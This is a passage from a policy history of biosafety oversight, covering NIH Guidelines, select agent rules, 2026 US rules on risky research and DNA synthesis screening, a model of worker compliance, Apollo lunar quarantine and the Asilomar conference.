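The most serious objection to a board like this is that it would be blamed for an accident but get little credit for a vaccine, so its members would have good reason to refuse too much or decide slowly. The harm would depend heavily on how high-risk research is defined. Under a narrow definition, the board would see a few unusual proposals a year, but a broad one could delay routine work on influenza, and a delay of several months during an outbreak can lead to deaths. A deadline for decisions and a route of appeal would help, provided that a missed deadline did not count as approval, since applicants would then benefit from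 the board's delay.

Finding expert members for the board is also difficult, because the people best able to judge an experiment on a dangerous virus mostly do similar work themselves, often with NIH money. The board would be poorly informed without them, but appointing them would bring back some of the old conflict of interest. Britain could partly avoid this problem because the Health and Safety Executive already employed specialist inspectors.

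A board that controls only federal funding would also have the same gap as the NIH Guidelines, because a company or foundation paying for its own experiments would not need the board's permission. Closing that gap would take a licence for the work itself, whoever paid for it, as Britain already required at Pirbright.

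## How laboratories are made to obey the rules

Governments have tried to make laboratories follow rules by licensing them, putting conditions on grants, passing local ordinances and making it a crime to hold certain microbes without permission. These methods apply to different people, and most of them rely on laboratories to report their own violations.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Who checks | What a violator can lose |
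|---|---|---|---|
| NIH Guidelines (1976) | Institutions with NIH money for recombinant DNA work | The institution's own biosafety committee | Grants |
| Cambridge ordinance (1977) | Every laboratory in the city that works with recombinant DNA | A city committee | Money, in daily fines, and the right to operate |
| British regulations (1978) | Anyone in Britain doing genetic manipulation | Government inspectors | Money, after a prosecution, and the right to continue |
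| US select agent rules (2002) | Anyone holding a listed pathogen or toxin | Federal inspectors | Registration, money or liberty |

The federal biosafety manual is missing from the table because it is not legally binding by itself. It gains force when someone with legal power adopts it. Under the select agent rules, for instance, laboratories should consider the manual when they write their safety plans, and a funder can make it a term of a grant. A private laboratory working on unlisted microbes with its own money can ignore the manual, although it still has a general legal duty to protect its staff.

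### Conditions on grants

If an institution receives NIH support for recombinant DNA work, the NIH Guidelines cover all such work there, including projects that NIH does not fund, according to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*. A single funded project is enough for this rule to apply, as NIH's *IBC Frequently Asked Questions* (2009) explains. A university therefore cannot avoid the Guidelines by using a private donation to fund a worrying experiment.

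NIH can punish a violation by suspending or ending the institution's grants for recombinant DNA work. It can also require its own advance approval for some or all of the institution's such projects. This requirement could delay the work of dozens of laboratories that had done nothing wrong, which gives their staff a reason to care whether other laboratories at the institution follow the rules.

An institutional biosafety committee does the daily checking. It needs at least five members, two of them with no other tie to the institution, according to NIH's *Tool for the Self-Assessment of the Institutional Biosafety Committee* (2009). The committee reviews each project's procedures, staff and facilities. Since June 2025, institutions have had to post its minutes publicly online, apart from permitted redactions.

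The committee's main weakness is that the institution appoints it and employs most of its members, and they usually learn about an experiment from the researcher who wants to do it. Institutions must tell NIH about significant violations and accidents within 30 days, and about more serious exposures immediately. NIH has also sent inspectors to some sites. But a committee can't report a violation it never hears about, and occasional inspections are unlikely to find it.

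The Guidelines also exclude a laboratory that grows ordinary tuberculosis bacteria but cover one that adds a harmless marker gene to the same bacteria. In August 2026 NIH proposed to remove this distinction. Its draft policy would cover toxins, most genetically modified organisms and natural microbes that cause human disease, according to a comparison by NIH (2026). An institution would have to give a written assurance of compliance, which NIH would approve for four years at a time. Comments closed on 19 October, and the final version will replace the Guidelines, according to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026). Compliance would still be a condition of NIH funding, so the policy would cover more microbes but no additional private companies.

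### An uncertified plasmid and an unapproved trial

Early in 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), were trying to clone the rat gene for insulin. They used a plasmid called pBR322, which colleagues at the university had built. The Guidelines required a certified plasmid, and although NIH's advisory committee had approved pBR322, the director had not yet certified it. When the researchers realised this, they destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a different plasmid. They announced their success that May.

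NIH certified pBR322 in July, so the experiment probably put no one in danger. It is more troubling that the public learned of the violation in September from a news story in *Science*, about six months after the researchers had destroyed the bacteria. Senators questioned the researchers at a hearing in November, but NIH did not take away their grants. The main consequences were some weeks of lost work and a good deal of embarrassment.

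The university later came close to a much larger penalty than NIH had imposed, this time under patent law, which was not designed to enforce biosafety rules. In the 1990s it sued the drug company Eli Lilly for infringing the university's insulin patents, and a trial judge held one of them unenforceable because of how the university had described its use of the plasmid to the patent office. An appeals court reversed that finding in 1997, though the university lost the case on other grounds.

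Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), broke the rules deliberately. He wanted to treat beta-thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease, by taking bone marrow from patients, exposing it to working copies of the gene they lacked and putting it back. UCLA's committee on human experiments had been considering his proposal for more than a year. In July 1980, before the committee decided, he treated one patient in Jerusalem and another in Naples. He had told the Jerusalem hospital that he would not use recombinant DNA, but he did. The committee rejected his proposal later that month.

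The treatment seems to have neither helped nor harmed the patients. After the *Los Angeles Times* reported it in October, NIH investigated and found that Cline had broken the rules on both human experiments and recombinant DNA. He resigned as head of his division at UCLA and lost some of his grants. For three years he had to attach NIH's findings to any new grant application, so every panel would read about the trial before deciding whether to fund him.

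These serious penalties applied to an experiment in two foreign countries that American inspectors had no right to enter. They worked because Cline wanted more NIH money, whereas a wealthy doctor with a private clinic could have ignored them.

### Cambridge, Congress and Britain

Cambridge, Massachusetts, relied on its ordinary power as a city to control what happens within its borders. Harvard had applied to build a containment laboratory for genetic research, and Mayor Al Vellucci, who enjoyed quarrelling with the university, asked whether its scientists might create an incurable disease. The city council opened hearings on 23 June 1976, the day NIH issued its Guidelines. Two weeks later it voted for a three-month moratorium and a review board of residents.

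The board included a nun, an engineer, a community activist and an ethicist. According to Distillations, its members visited laboratories, heard more than 100 hours of testimony and staged a debate between David Baltimore and George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed the research. In February 1977 the city passed an ordinance based on their advice. It made the NIH Guidelines binding on every laboratory in Cambridge, whoever paid for the work, and added a few requirements.

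After months of study, the residents accepted most of the scientists' rules and mainly changed who had to follow them. This is some evidence against the fear that lay people would ban what they did not understand, although one board in a university city is a small sample.

A city's law applies only within its boundary, however, so a laboratory could avoid it by moving elsewhere. Ann Arbor, San Diego and Princeton also debated restrictions, and biologists worried about having to follow different rules in each town.

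A national law would have solved that problem. Early in 1977 Representative Richard Ottinger of New York proposed making the Guidelines compulsory, with fines of up to $50,000 and imprisonment for violations. Senator Kennedy's proposed commission would have licensed laboratories, and most of its 11 members would have been non-scientists. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills, but none became law.

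The biologists' lobbying was only part of the reason. Members of Congress also disagreed over whether a federal law should override stricter local ones like Cambridge's, and new evidence was making the hazard look smaller. Kennedy stopped pressing for his bill in September 1977, the month the UCSF violation became public. Although the violation was proven, it did little to help the bill because it had hurt nobody and was easy to present as confusion over paperwork.

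Berg told Congress that laws to govern scientific inquiry would "discourage and disillusion young scientists". Britain offers a partial test of his warning. From August 1978, anyone planning genetic manipulation there had to notify the Health and Safety Executive and a national advisory group in advance. The rule covered companies as well as universities. It required only notification, and the advisory group could only advise. But the Executive's inspectors could already stop dangerous work at any workplace, and they now knew from the notices where genetic manipulation was planned.

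British molecular biology continued to do well, which counts against the strongest versions of Berg's warning. This does not settle the matter, because a notification rule is much lighter than Kennedy's licensing commission, but it suggests that the United States could have extended oversight to private companies with little harm to research by requiring them to notify a regulator.

### The select agent programme

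Congress was quicker to use criminal law against people who might spread disease on purpose. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory technician with links to white supremacist groups, ordered plague bacteria by post from a commercial supplier. Prosecutors could charge him only with fraud, because possessing the bacteria was legal. Congress responded with a law that regulated transfers of dangerous agents, but laboratories that already had them did not need to register.

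In the autumn of 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Investigators had no complete list of the laboratories that held anthrax, because none existed. Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 created the present programme, which the CDC and the Department of Agriculture run together.

A laboratory must now register before it can possess a select agent. The FBI checks the people who will have access, and inspectors visit before registration and at least every three years after that. Someone who knowingly holds an agent without registering can go to prison for up to five years. For other violations, the law set fines of up to $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for an institution, and the government has since raised these limits with inflation.

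In February 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught *Brucella* while cleaning equipment, and the university did not report it. An activist, Edward Hammond, obtained the records in 2007 under a state public records law. The CDC then suspended all the university's select agent work, and the university later paid a $1 million fine. The penalty was heavy by the standards of the NIH Guidelines, but it came only after an outsider found the violation.

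The registration system would also have had trouble stopping the crime that led to it. The FBI concluded that the letters came from Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Research Council committee later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was the kind of expert a registered laboratory would have employed. Background checks may catch some such people, but registration is better at stopping outsiders like Harris.

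In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that no federal agency knew how many high-containment laboratories the country had. In 2016 it counted 21 occasions between 2003 and 2015 when laboratories wrongly believed they had killed an agent. The programme's own officials had identified only ten of the 21.

In 2017 GAO concluded that the programme was not independent enough, because the CDC and the Department of Agriculture both had registered laboratories of their own. They had begun to inspect each other's laboratories, which was better than inspecting their own, but each still depended on the goodwill of a partner it was supposed to criticise. GAO also found that the programme had not identified the riskiest activities, so its inspectors might be spending their time on the wrong things. Checking an inventory of vials, for instance,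 can take many hours, yet a thief could leave every vial in place and grow bacteria from a tiny sample.

### The warehouse in Reedley

The select agent rules don't cover many microbes that call for BSL-3, including the tuberculosis bacterium. A private laboratory that works on these microbes needs no federal registration. Large companies often follow the NIH Guidelines voluntarily, partly because insurers, business partners and local authorities expect it, but people with something to hide are the least likely to do so.

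In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, a code enforcement officer in the small city of Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running through the wall of a supposedly empty warehouse. Inside she found a laboratory with refrigerators full of samples and almost 1,000 mice. The containers had labels for pathogens including HIV, malaria and the COVID-19 virus. The company behind the laboratory made cheap medical tests. Mondaq's *Biotechnology And National Security* describes the laboratory as lacking the required licences and any biosafety oversight.

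Federal officials had surprisingly little to enforce. The CDC saw no sign of select agents, but it relied on labels and did not test the samples. House committee investigators later reported that one freezer had been labeled "Ebola". Local officials eventually used their public health and building powers to have everything destroyed. Prosecutors charged the man who ran the company with selling misbranded tests and lying to regulators.

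Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* argues that the United States depends too much on finding hidden laboratories by accident. The Reedley case supports this, since a hose led to the discovery of the warehouse. Requiring a licence for every laboratory with dangerous microbes would not by itself have revealed the warehouse, because its owners would probably not have applied. But it would have given the first official to enter a simple reason to close it, and it might have led suppliers to ask for a licence number before delivering anything.

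### The 2025 order

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety and security of biological research. It ended federal support for some gain-of-function research abroad and suspended other dangerous gain-of-function work until officials had written a new policy, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026). Gain-of-function research gives a microbe new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily. The order also called for new rules on buying synthetic DNA and much harsher terms in research grants.

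The new policy came 14 months later, on 20 July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for work that is likely to make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, if the consequences for society could be serious. The seven ways include helping the agent resist drugs, infect new hosts or evade a vaccine. A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms. The restraint on mirror life is therefore no longer purely voluntary for scientists with US federal grants.

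Researchers must state in writing whether a proposal could fall under the ban. If it might, a committee at their own institution assesses the risks, and a single national review body then advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days. The review body adopts part of the idea behind the Risky Research Review Act, but the funding agencies set it up themselves, and it can only make recommendations.

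The penalties are much stronger than those in the NIH Guidelines. A violator can immediately lose all current federal funding and be ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. The government may also treat one researcher's violation as the institution's. Grant terms must be written so that violations can fall under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. The Act lets the government recover three times its losses. It also lets private citizens who expose a fraud sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the recovery, usually 15–30%. If a court counted an entire $1 million grant as the loss, the institution could owe $3 million plus fines, and a technician who reported the fraud could receive $450,000 to $900,000.

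That may matter more than any inspection, since a technician sees what happens in the laboratory every day. It could also encourage weak lawsuits, because the definitions are easy to dispute. The American Society for Microbiology's statement on the policy (ASM 2026) objects that the banned categories are broad enough to impede work on infectious diseases. A vague rule with a five-year penalty is likely to make cautious researchers avoid legitimate projects as well as dangerous ones.

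The review body may also audit up to 25% of the statements in which researchers declare that their work is not dangerous. Suppose it audits the full 25% at random, and that an audit always exposes a false statement. A researcher who makes one false statement has a 25% chance of exposure, and one who makes four has a chance of

1 − 0.75^4 ≈ 68%.

But 25% is a ceiling, and the policy sets no minimum. If the body audits only 1%, the chance over four statements falls to about 4%. The number of audits will depend on the body's staff and budget. An audit of paperwork will also sometimes miss a lie.

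Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review committees, and the earlier suspension stays in force until the new system is working. Institutions that receive federal life sciences money must also report dangerous work that other funders pay for. Laboratories with no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar checks, and are warned that not doing so could count against them if they later apply for funding. The policy leaves the select agent rules unchanged and states that stopping the research everywhere in the United States would require a new statute.

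### Screening orders for DNA

Many laboratories buy synthetic DNA from companies that make it to order, so a supplier can check a customer before an experiment begins, which is an advantage over inspecting laboratories every few years. The supplier is also independent of the laboratory. Gene synthesis companies began screening orders voluntarily in the mid-2000s, after scientists built poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). In 2024 the White House required recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy from companies that screen.

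A stricter policy replaced that framework on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline in the executive order. Researchers with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the main duties of these suppliers:

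- They must verify their customers and screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA.
- They must use screening systems that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, and keep records for at least eight years.
- New benchtop machines must refuse to make a sequence unless a verified system has authorised it, with limited exceptions for offline use.

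The rules take full effect in October 2027, and violations carry funding penalties similar to those in the July policy. NIST will also test suppliers and screening systems by trying to get dangerous orders past them. This makes the policy considerably stronger than the 2024 framework, which relied mostly on suppliers to vouch for themselves.

Specialists have welcomed the US policy on synthetic DNA with reservations. Kevin Esvelt, one of the biologists behind the mirror-life warning, thinks it will make misuse harder but worries about sequences below the 50-nucleotide limit. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that benchtop machines already in laboratories can stay there, since the policy only encourages manufacturers to buy them back. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, quotes both. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that NIST will get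 enough money to do so much work so quickly.

Here too, the rules leave a gap for private customers. A supplier that serves both federal grantees and private customers may find it simplest to screen everyone, but one with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Screening also puts a company at a disadvantage if its competitors skip it. This helps explain why American DNA manufacturers joined the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI in signing an open letter for compulsory screening in June 2026. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes the letter. Companies that ask for regulation may want rules that suit them, and Hopkins's *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026) lists regulatory capture among the risks. However, most of the manufacturers had already accepted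 this duty voluntarily.

Bills in Congress would cover private buyers. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act in January 2026. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make gene synthesis companies screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. It would also require a review of gaps in federal biosecurity powers. A House bill on the security of DNA synthesis followed on 31 August and went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026).

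These bills and the Risky Research Review Act will each lapse unless Congress passes them by 3 January 2027, when its present term ends. Sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. NTI wants the next Congress to merge the two screening bills and enact them early in its term, and the Department of Commerce to issue binding rules within a year. Even on that timetable, private buyers might not face compulsory screening until 2028, after the rules for federal grantees have taken full effect.

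## Why people inside a regime comply or cut corners

Inspectors and auditors see very little of what happens in a laboratory. When a worker alone in a room tears a glove, she decides whether to report it. Her decision depends partly on what she stands to gain or lose, and partly on whether she believes the hazard is real.

### One worker's choice

As a simple model, suppose that a worker follows a rule when

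*C* < *pL* + *qF*.

*C* is the burden compliance puts on her in time, effort or discomfort. *p* is her estimate of the chance that breaking the rule will do harm, and *L* is her personal loss if it does, including any distress at hurting others. *q* is the chance that someone catches her, and *F* is the penalty.

A hypothetical technician in the Lunar Receiving Laboratory tears a glove while handling lunar dust. If she reports it, she goes into quarantine, which she would pay $2,000 to avoid. If she stays silent and the dust is deadly, she could infect her family, a loss she puts at $10 million. She accepts Mueller's odds of one in 100 million, so her expected loss from infecting them is 10 cents. She thinks she has a 5% chance of being caught and losing a job worth $20,000 to her, so her expected loss from punishment is $1,000. Together, these are about half the $2,000 she would pay to avoid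 quarantine, so she keeps quiet. If the tear had instead exposed her to a bacterium with a one-in-1,000 chance of infecting her family, her expected loss from infecting them would be $10,000, and she would report it.

Her employer could change most of these numbers. Having people work in pairs might raise the chance of discovery to 15%, making the threat worth $3,000. Paying her $1,500 for her time in quarantine would cut the cost of reporting to $500. Either change would be enough to make reporting cheaper than hiding the tear. A heavier penalty for concealment would also work. But if the laboratory fined staff $5,000 for tearing a glove, reporting would cost her $7,000, and she would have more reason to hide the tear.

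Of the factors that affect whether a worker complies, her estimate of the danger is the hardest to change. Training can correct her if she underestimates a real hazard, but honest training can't make her fear a risk of one in a hundred million.

Few people make calculations like these, and many follow rules out of habit or professional pride. The model is still useful for finding where a regime relies on people to act against their own interests. NASA's regime in Houston relied on technicians to report exposures that could put them in quarantine. Carter reports that technicians had to agree that they would not break out if ordered into quarantine and that their next of kin would not claim their bodies if they died.

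### Rocks, germs and a deadline

Most of the scientists waiting to study the lunar samples thought the Moon was sterile. NASA had awarded contracts to 142 principal investigators, who could make their reputations with the first results. The lunar quarantine delayed their work and left them less rock to study.

The argument over how much lunar rock to use in quarantine tests lasted for years. In June 1967 the Baylor medical school in Houston submitted a 554-page draft plan for biological tests, and many investigators complained that it "wasted" lunar material. According to Apollo Explorer, the Interagency Committee heard that month that acceptable tests would need about 1.2 kilograms. Scientists had recommended using no more than 5% of the material for quarantine tests, so the astronauts would have to bring back 24 kilograms, roughly the whole planned load.

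Vishniac, the biologist on the committee, had already suggested simpler tests. He argued that if planetary exploration continued, any alien organisms would eventually reach the Earth whatever precautions people took, so the laboratory should look only for infectious organisms that were a clear danger. Some managers in Houston privately welcomed the idea because they thought the procedures were becoming unworkable. Vishniac was not their ally, and he later fought NASA over opening the capsule at sea, so their approval doesn't count against his argument.

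Persa Bell, a physicist, became the laboratory's manager in the summer of 1967. He made clear to the biomedical staff that he considered quarantine a waste of time and money and a hindrance to analysing the samples. He and Kemmerer, the quarantine control officer, soon barely spoke to each other. Bell spent most of his time on a laboratory for measuring faint radioactivity, and he approved so many improvements that workers tore up several nearly finished rooms to install newer equipment.

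Their superiors, Wilmot Hess and Charles Berry, were rivals too. Hess ran science in Houston and had the support of the geologists, while Berry ran medical operations and had the support of the biologists and the Public Health Service. Carter writes that Hess won control of the laboratory because few people believed quarantine was more important than research. But the geologist Elbert King remembered Berry winning nearly every argument because the centre's director backed him. Both accounts may be right, since Hess's side ran the building but had to accept the quarantine rules. Sencer complained that some staff treated quarantine as an imposition, doing it in the easiest way possible and hoping it would go away.

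For senior managers, the main drawback of a strict quarantine was that it might make them miss President Kennedy's deadline. A delay would be public, and everyone would know whom to blame. Letting out a lunar organism would be far worse, but they did not expect to find one. The National Research Council accepts that NASA put the missions and the crews ahead of protecting the Earth, but adds that those were the priorities NASA had been given.

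### The open hatch and the staff in Houston

The National Research Council blames the unreported breaches in Houston partly on the gaps in containment at sea. Staff knew about the plan to open the capsule in the Pacific, so their own security seemed less important to them.

The model shows why this could affect even a technician who took lunar germs seriously. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that any dangerous organism has already escaped at sea. Her carelessness can then endanger the world only in the remaining 10% of cases, so she has a tenth as much reason to be careful for the world's sake. She would still have a reason to avoid breathing the dust herself.

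John Hodge, who had led the inspection of the laboratory, gave this argument some support when he later described the precautions after the crew left the capsule in the water as a kind of game. But the National Research Council's report includes no survey of the staff, and many of them thought the Moon was obviously sterile, which was already reason enough to be careless. Nobody can now tell how many would have reported their torn gloves if the hatch had stayed shut.

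The council recommends designing a quarantine plan for Mars samples that has no known gaps and explaining it fully to everyone involved. It thinks that ordering people to comply will not be enough, especially when the chance of finding an infectious organism is small.

### A sick astronaut

According to Apollo Explorer, NASA's rule was to send a critically ill astronaut to hospital whether or not doctors recognised the illness. The living quarters in Houston had equipment for routine tests and minor surgery, but not for every medical problem.

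Moving one patient could save at most one life, but it could also release an organism that the quarantine would otherwise have contained and that would kill all 3.6 billion people on Earth. Counting lives would favour the move only if the chance of this was below one in 3.6 billion. Both odds Mueller gave Congress were higher than that, and an unexplained illness would have raised them further.

Carl Sagan and the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal objected to the rule at a meeting in Houston in January 1967. Apollo Explorer says that nobody seems to have contested it, and suggests that this may reveal how small people really thought the risk was. Despite the objections, the rule is easier to understand if NASA's managers privately thought the danger was much smaller than Mueller's figures. They may also have cared more about a colleague dying in quarantine than about a remote danger to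 strangers. And if they thought any organism would already have escaped into the Pacific, they would have expected moving the patient to do little further harm.

Astronauts had a reason to hide mild symptoms, because an unexplained change in their health could prolong their confinement. Less than a week after returning to Earth, Michael Collins was asked to comment on the laboratory's operations and replied, "I want out." Regular examinations and blood tests made symptoms harder to hide, and the rule helped by assuring astronauts that they would get proper treatment, which gave them less reason to try. A better-equipped ward would have given them much of the same reassurance without breaking quarantine.

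### What NASA told the public

In February 1966 Robert Seamans, NASA's deputy administrator, told a House subcommittee that although the probability was very low, "we, of course, must not take any risks." Late in 1968, several magazines ran articles about the laboratory, and NASA held a press conference to head off a scare. Hess and Kemmerer said NASA was taking every precaution. When a reporter asked what they would do if something turned up in the lunar material, Kemmerer joked that they would panic, then said they would extend the quarantine and isolate the organism. Nobody had written detailed emergency procedures. Hodge's team delivered its long list of deficiencies that December.

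In June 1969, John Pickering, who directed lunar receiving operations, told reporters that the precautions went well beyond the state of the art. By then NASA had seen containment fail throughout the March rehearsal and was planning to open the hatch at sea.

Degroot found archival evidence that officials knew the quarantine would probably fail if lunar germs existed, and that they oversold it anyway, according to History News Network's *Science Historian*. NASA told the public that lunar life was very unlikely, which officials believed and which was true. But it also assured the public that the barriers would hold, which its own inspections contradicted.

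NASA had good reason to exaggerate how well its barriers worked. Thousands of people had written to it about moon germs, and Michael Crichton's *The Andromeda Strain*, a novel about a deadly microbe from space, was a bestseller. Admitting that the barriers leaked could have led to demands for a delay. An outbreak would have exposed the lie most dramatically, but officials did not expect one, so they had little fear of being caught.

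### Why biologists held back

Biologists working on recombinant DNA had strong reasons to cut corners too. The first laboratory to isolate an important gene would get most of the credit, and the UCSF team that used an uncertified plasmid was racing other groups to clone the insulin gene.

But a biologist who broke the 1974 moratorium could not easily have benefited from it. Scientists earn credit by publishing their work, and a paper describing a forbidden experiment would have revealed the violation. In the model's terms, the chance of being caught was close to 100% for anyone who wanted the reward. By contrast, a geologist in Houston could publish a paper on lunar chemistry without mentioning a torn glove. A company that keeps its methods secret can also profit without revealing what it did, so professional restraint is harder to rely on in such companies.

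Accepting a short delay also protected biologists from worse outcomes. They feared that Congress would regulate their work, and the lawyers at Asilomar had warned them about personal liability. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* describes the scientists as announcing their own restraint before outsiders could impose it.

Some signatories also had a financial interest. *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025) notes that Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer applied for a patent on their method in 1974, the year they signed the letter calling for the pause. US patents then lasted 17 years from the grant, which came in 1980, so a pause of a few months did not shorten the patent's term. A legal ban on the technique could have made the patent almost worthless. Restraint was therefore compatible with profit, but this does not show that they signed for money. Cohen was reluctant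 to seek a patent until Stanford's licensing office persuaded him.

### Asilomar's narrow agenda

At the fiftieth-anniversary meeting in 2025, the historian Luis Campos described three competing accounts of Asilomar: that it was a model of responsible self-government, that it needlessly disrupted research, and that it was an elitist and self-serving attempt to avoid regulation.

Critics including Sheldon Krimsky, who served on the Cambridge review board, and the historian Susan Wright objected to how the organisers defined the problem. The meeting covered laboratory accidents but not biological weapons or the ethics of altering human genes. Biologists could claim to be the best judges of laboratory accidents, so choosing that subject also helped decide who would be in charge. Once they had agreed on barriers, they could resume work without a wider debate about whether it should go ahead.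 In 2025 J. Benjamin Hurlbut, who studies science and democracy, argued that this approach may win public acquiescence in the short run but eventually breeds distrust.

The omission of weapons was serious, because the Soviet Union was then starting a large secret programme to apply genetic engineering to biological weapons. The organisers could reasonably say that diplomats were dealing with the subject, since a treaty banning these weapons came into force a month after the meeting, but the Soviet programme went ahead anyway.

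The organisers argue in their defence that they had only a few days and needed an agreement. The participants could barely agree on laboratory safety, and adding weapons and human genetics might have left them without one. The narrow statement they produced committed them to specific precautions, which NIH could turn into rules.

The 2025 meeting offers a rough comparison with the one in 1975. About 300 people from 25 countries, including artists, social scientists and indigenous organisations as well as biologists, discussed five broad themes. They produced 27 documents called entreaties, each needing support from only 10% of participants. Making Science Public points out that the entreaties ask other people to act and commit their signers to nothing, so they contain no promises that a regulator could turn into rules. This supports the 1975 organisers' approach but is not conclusive, because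 the 2025 meeting was designed to air many views and had no moratorium to lift.

The defence justifies the narrow agenda better than it justifies the narrow guest list. Outsiders could have joined the discussion at Asilomar without widening its agenda, and the Cambridge board later showed that residents could handle the technical detail. The organisers did admit reporters, which suggests they weren't planning to keep the public uninformed, but reporters had no say in the rules.

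Scientists' self-interest probably helped to get the Asilomar precautions adopted, and it did not make them bad. It became a problem when safety conflicted with scientists' autonomy, as it did over Senator Kennedy's bill in 1977.

### When self-interest helped

The National Research Council contrasts the lunar laboratory with the CDC and the Army's infectious disease institute, where staff handle organisms that can really infect them. Fear of infection gives those workers a reason to wear their gloves properly. It is less useful against hazards they do not notice, as when CDC staff sent out live anthrax in 2014, thinking it was dead. It also gives workers little reason to worry about a leaking drain that threatens only farms outside the fence.

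NASA also had selfish reasons for some of its precautions. It isolated the Apollo 11 crew before launch, partly because an astronaut who came home with an ordinary cold might have started a panic about a lunar plague. One official worried that NASA would spend forever trying to convince everyone that the illness had not come from the Moon.

The quarantine also helped NASA justify the laboratory to Congress, so geologists and engineers who disliked the quarantine needed it to get the building they wanted. In March 1966 a House subcommittee cut the laboratory from NASA's budget. NASA surveyed eight other sites and returned on 31 March with a fuller case, in which Mueller stressed the agency's cooperation with the Public Health Service. The subcommittee restored the money, according to Apollo Explorer.

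That reason to cooperate became much weaker once Congress approved the money in August. But NASA still wanted the health agencies to certify the laboratory, so Sencer's April 1969 threat to refuse carried some weight with managers who were desperate to launch on time.

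## How containment is relaxed, ended and started again

After the Apollo 11 crew came home healthy, NASA's managers had less reason to fear a dispute with the health agencies. The hot garments and three weeks of confinement were as much trouble as before, while the danger seemed smaller with each flight. People in that position usually loosen the rules. They may have learned that the hazard is smaller than they feared, or they may have got used to ignoring it. Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, found that NASA came to accept a known fault more readily each time a flight survived it, a process she called the normalisation of deviance.

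Learning and erosion look much the same from outside, because in both cases the rules get weaker and usually nothing happens. Three questions help to tell them apart:

- Did the people relaxing the rule first get evidence that could have gone against them?
- Did someone with no stake in the answer make the decision?
- Could they restore the rule in time if they turned out to be wrong?

### The end of lunar quarantine

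The isolation garments were the first Apollo quarantine measure to be dropped. NASA's *When Biospheres Collide* (2015) reports that Armstrong and Collins, of Apollo 11, had nearly reached the limit of what they could tolerate in the garments by the time their helicopter landed on the carrier. In November 1969 the Interagency Committee let the Apollo 12 crew wear ordinary flight suits and respirators instead. This reduced protection only slightly, because the garments had probably leaked and the capsule vented into the air.

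Ending the quarantine itself required better evidence, most of which came from the samples. The laboratory set aside about 100 grams of lunar material for the first biological tests, taking it from the rock cores because they had had the least contact with contaminants from Earth. Technicians injected mice with lunar material and exposed fish and cockroaches to it. A negative result would count as evidence even if the barriers had leaked, because a leak could have let Earth microbes into the samples and caused a false alarm but was unlikely to hide a lunar organism.

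Apollo 12 led to something close to a false alarm. The crew brought back a camera from Surveyor 3, a robotic lander that had been on the Moon for two and a half years, and the laboratory found living bacteria from Earth inside it. Carter writes that the bacteria had survived on the Moon, which renewed the debate about life elsewhere. Scientific American's *Should the Moon Be Quarantined?* reports that experts now think people contaminated the camera after its return.

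NASA quarantined the crews of Apollo 11, 12 and 14; Apollo 13 did not land on the Moon. On 30 April 1971 George Low, NASA's acting administrator, followed the Interagency Committee's recommendation and announced that later crews would not need quarantine. He cited the results from all three missions. Scientific American attributes the decision to the samples from Apollo 11 and 12, but NASA had those before it quarantined the Apollo 14 crew.

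Three landing sites are not many. If organisms lived at a fraction *f* of the possible sites, the chance that three sites picked at random would all miss them is

(1 − *f*)³.

This probability stays above 5% until *f* reaches about 63%, so three clean sites could not by themselves rule out life on half of the Moon. The samples' chemistry made the case against life much stronger. They contained almost no water and very little carbon, and scientists had no particular reason to expect a more hospitable surface at the next site.

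The later quarantines also protected less than they seemed to. NASA began sending Apollo 11 samples to outside scientists on 12 September 1969, two months before Apollo 12 flew. From then on, quarantining a crew could protect the Earth only from organisms that lived at the new landing site but not at the first. About a quarter of the lunar material Apollo collected came back under quarantine, according to slides from the National Academies.

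The decision to end the quarantine does fairly well on the first two questions. NASA had evidence. It also wanted the quarantine over, but the committee that recommended ending it included health and agriculture officials who had little to gain from that.

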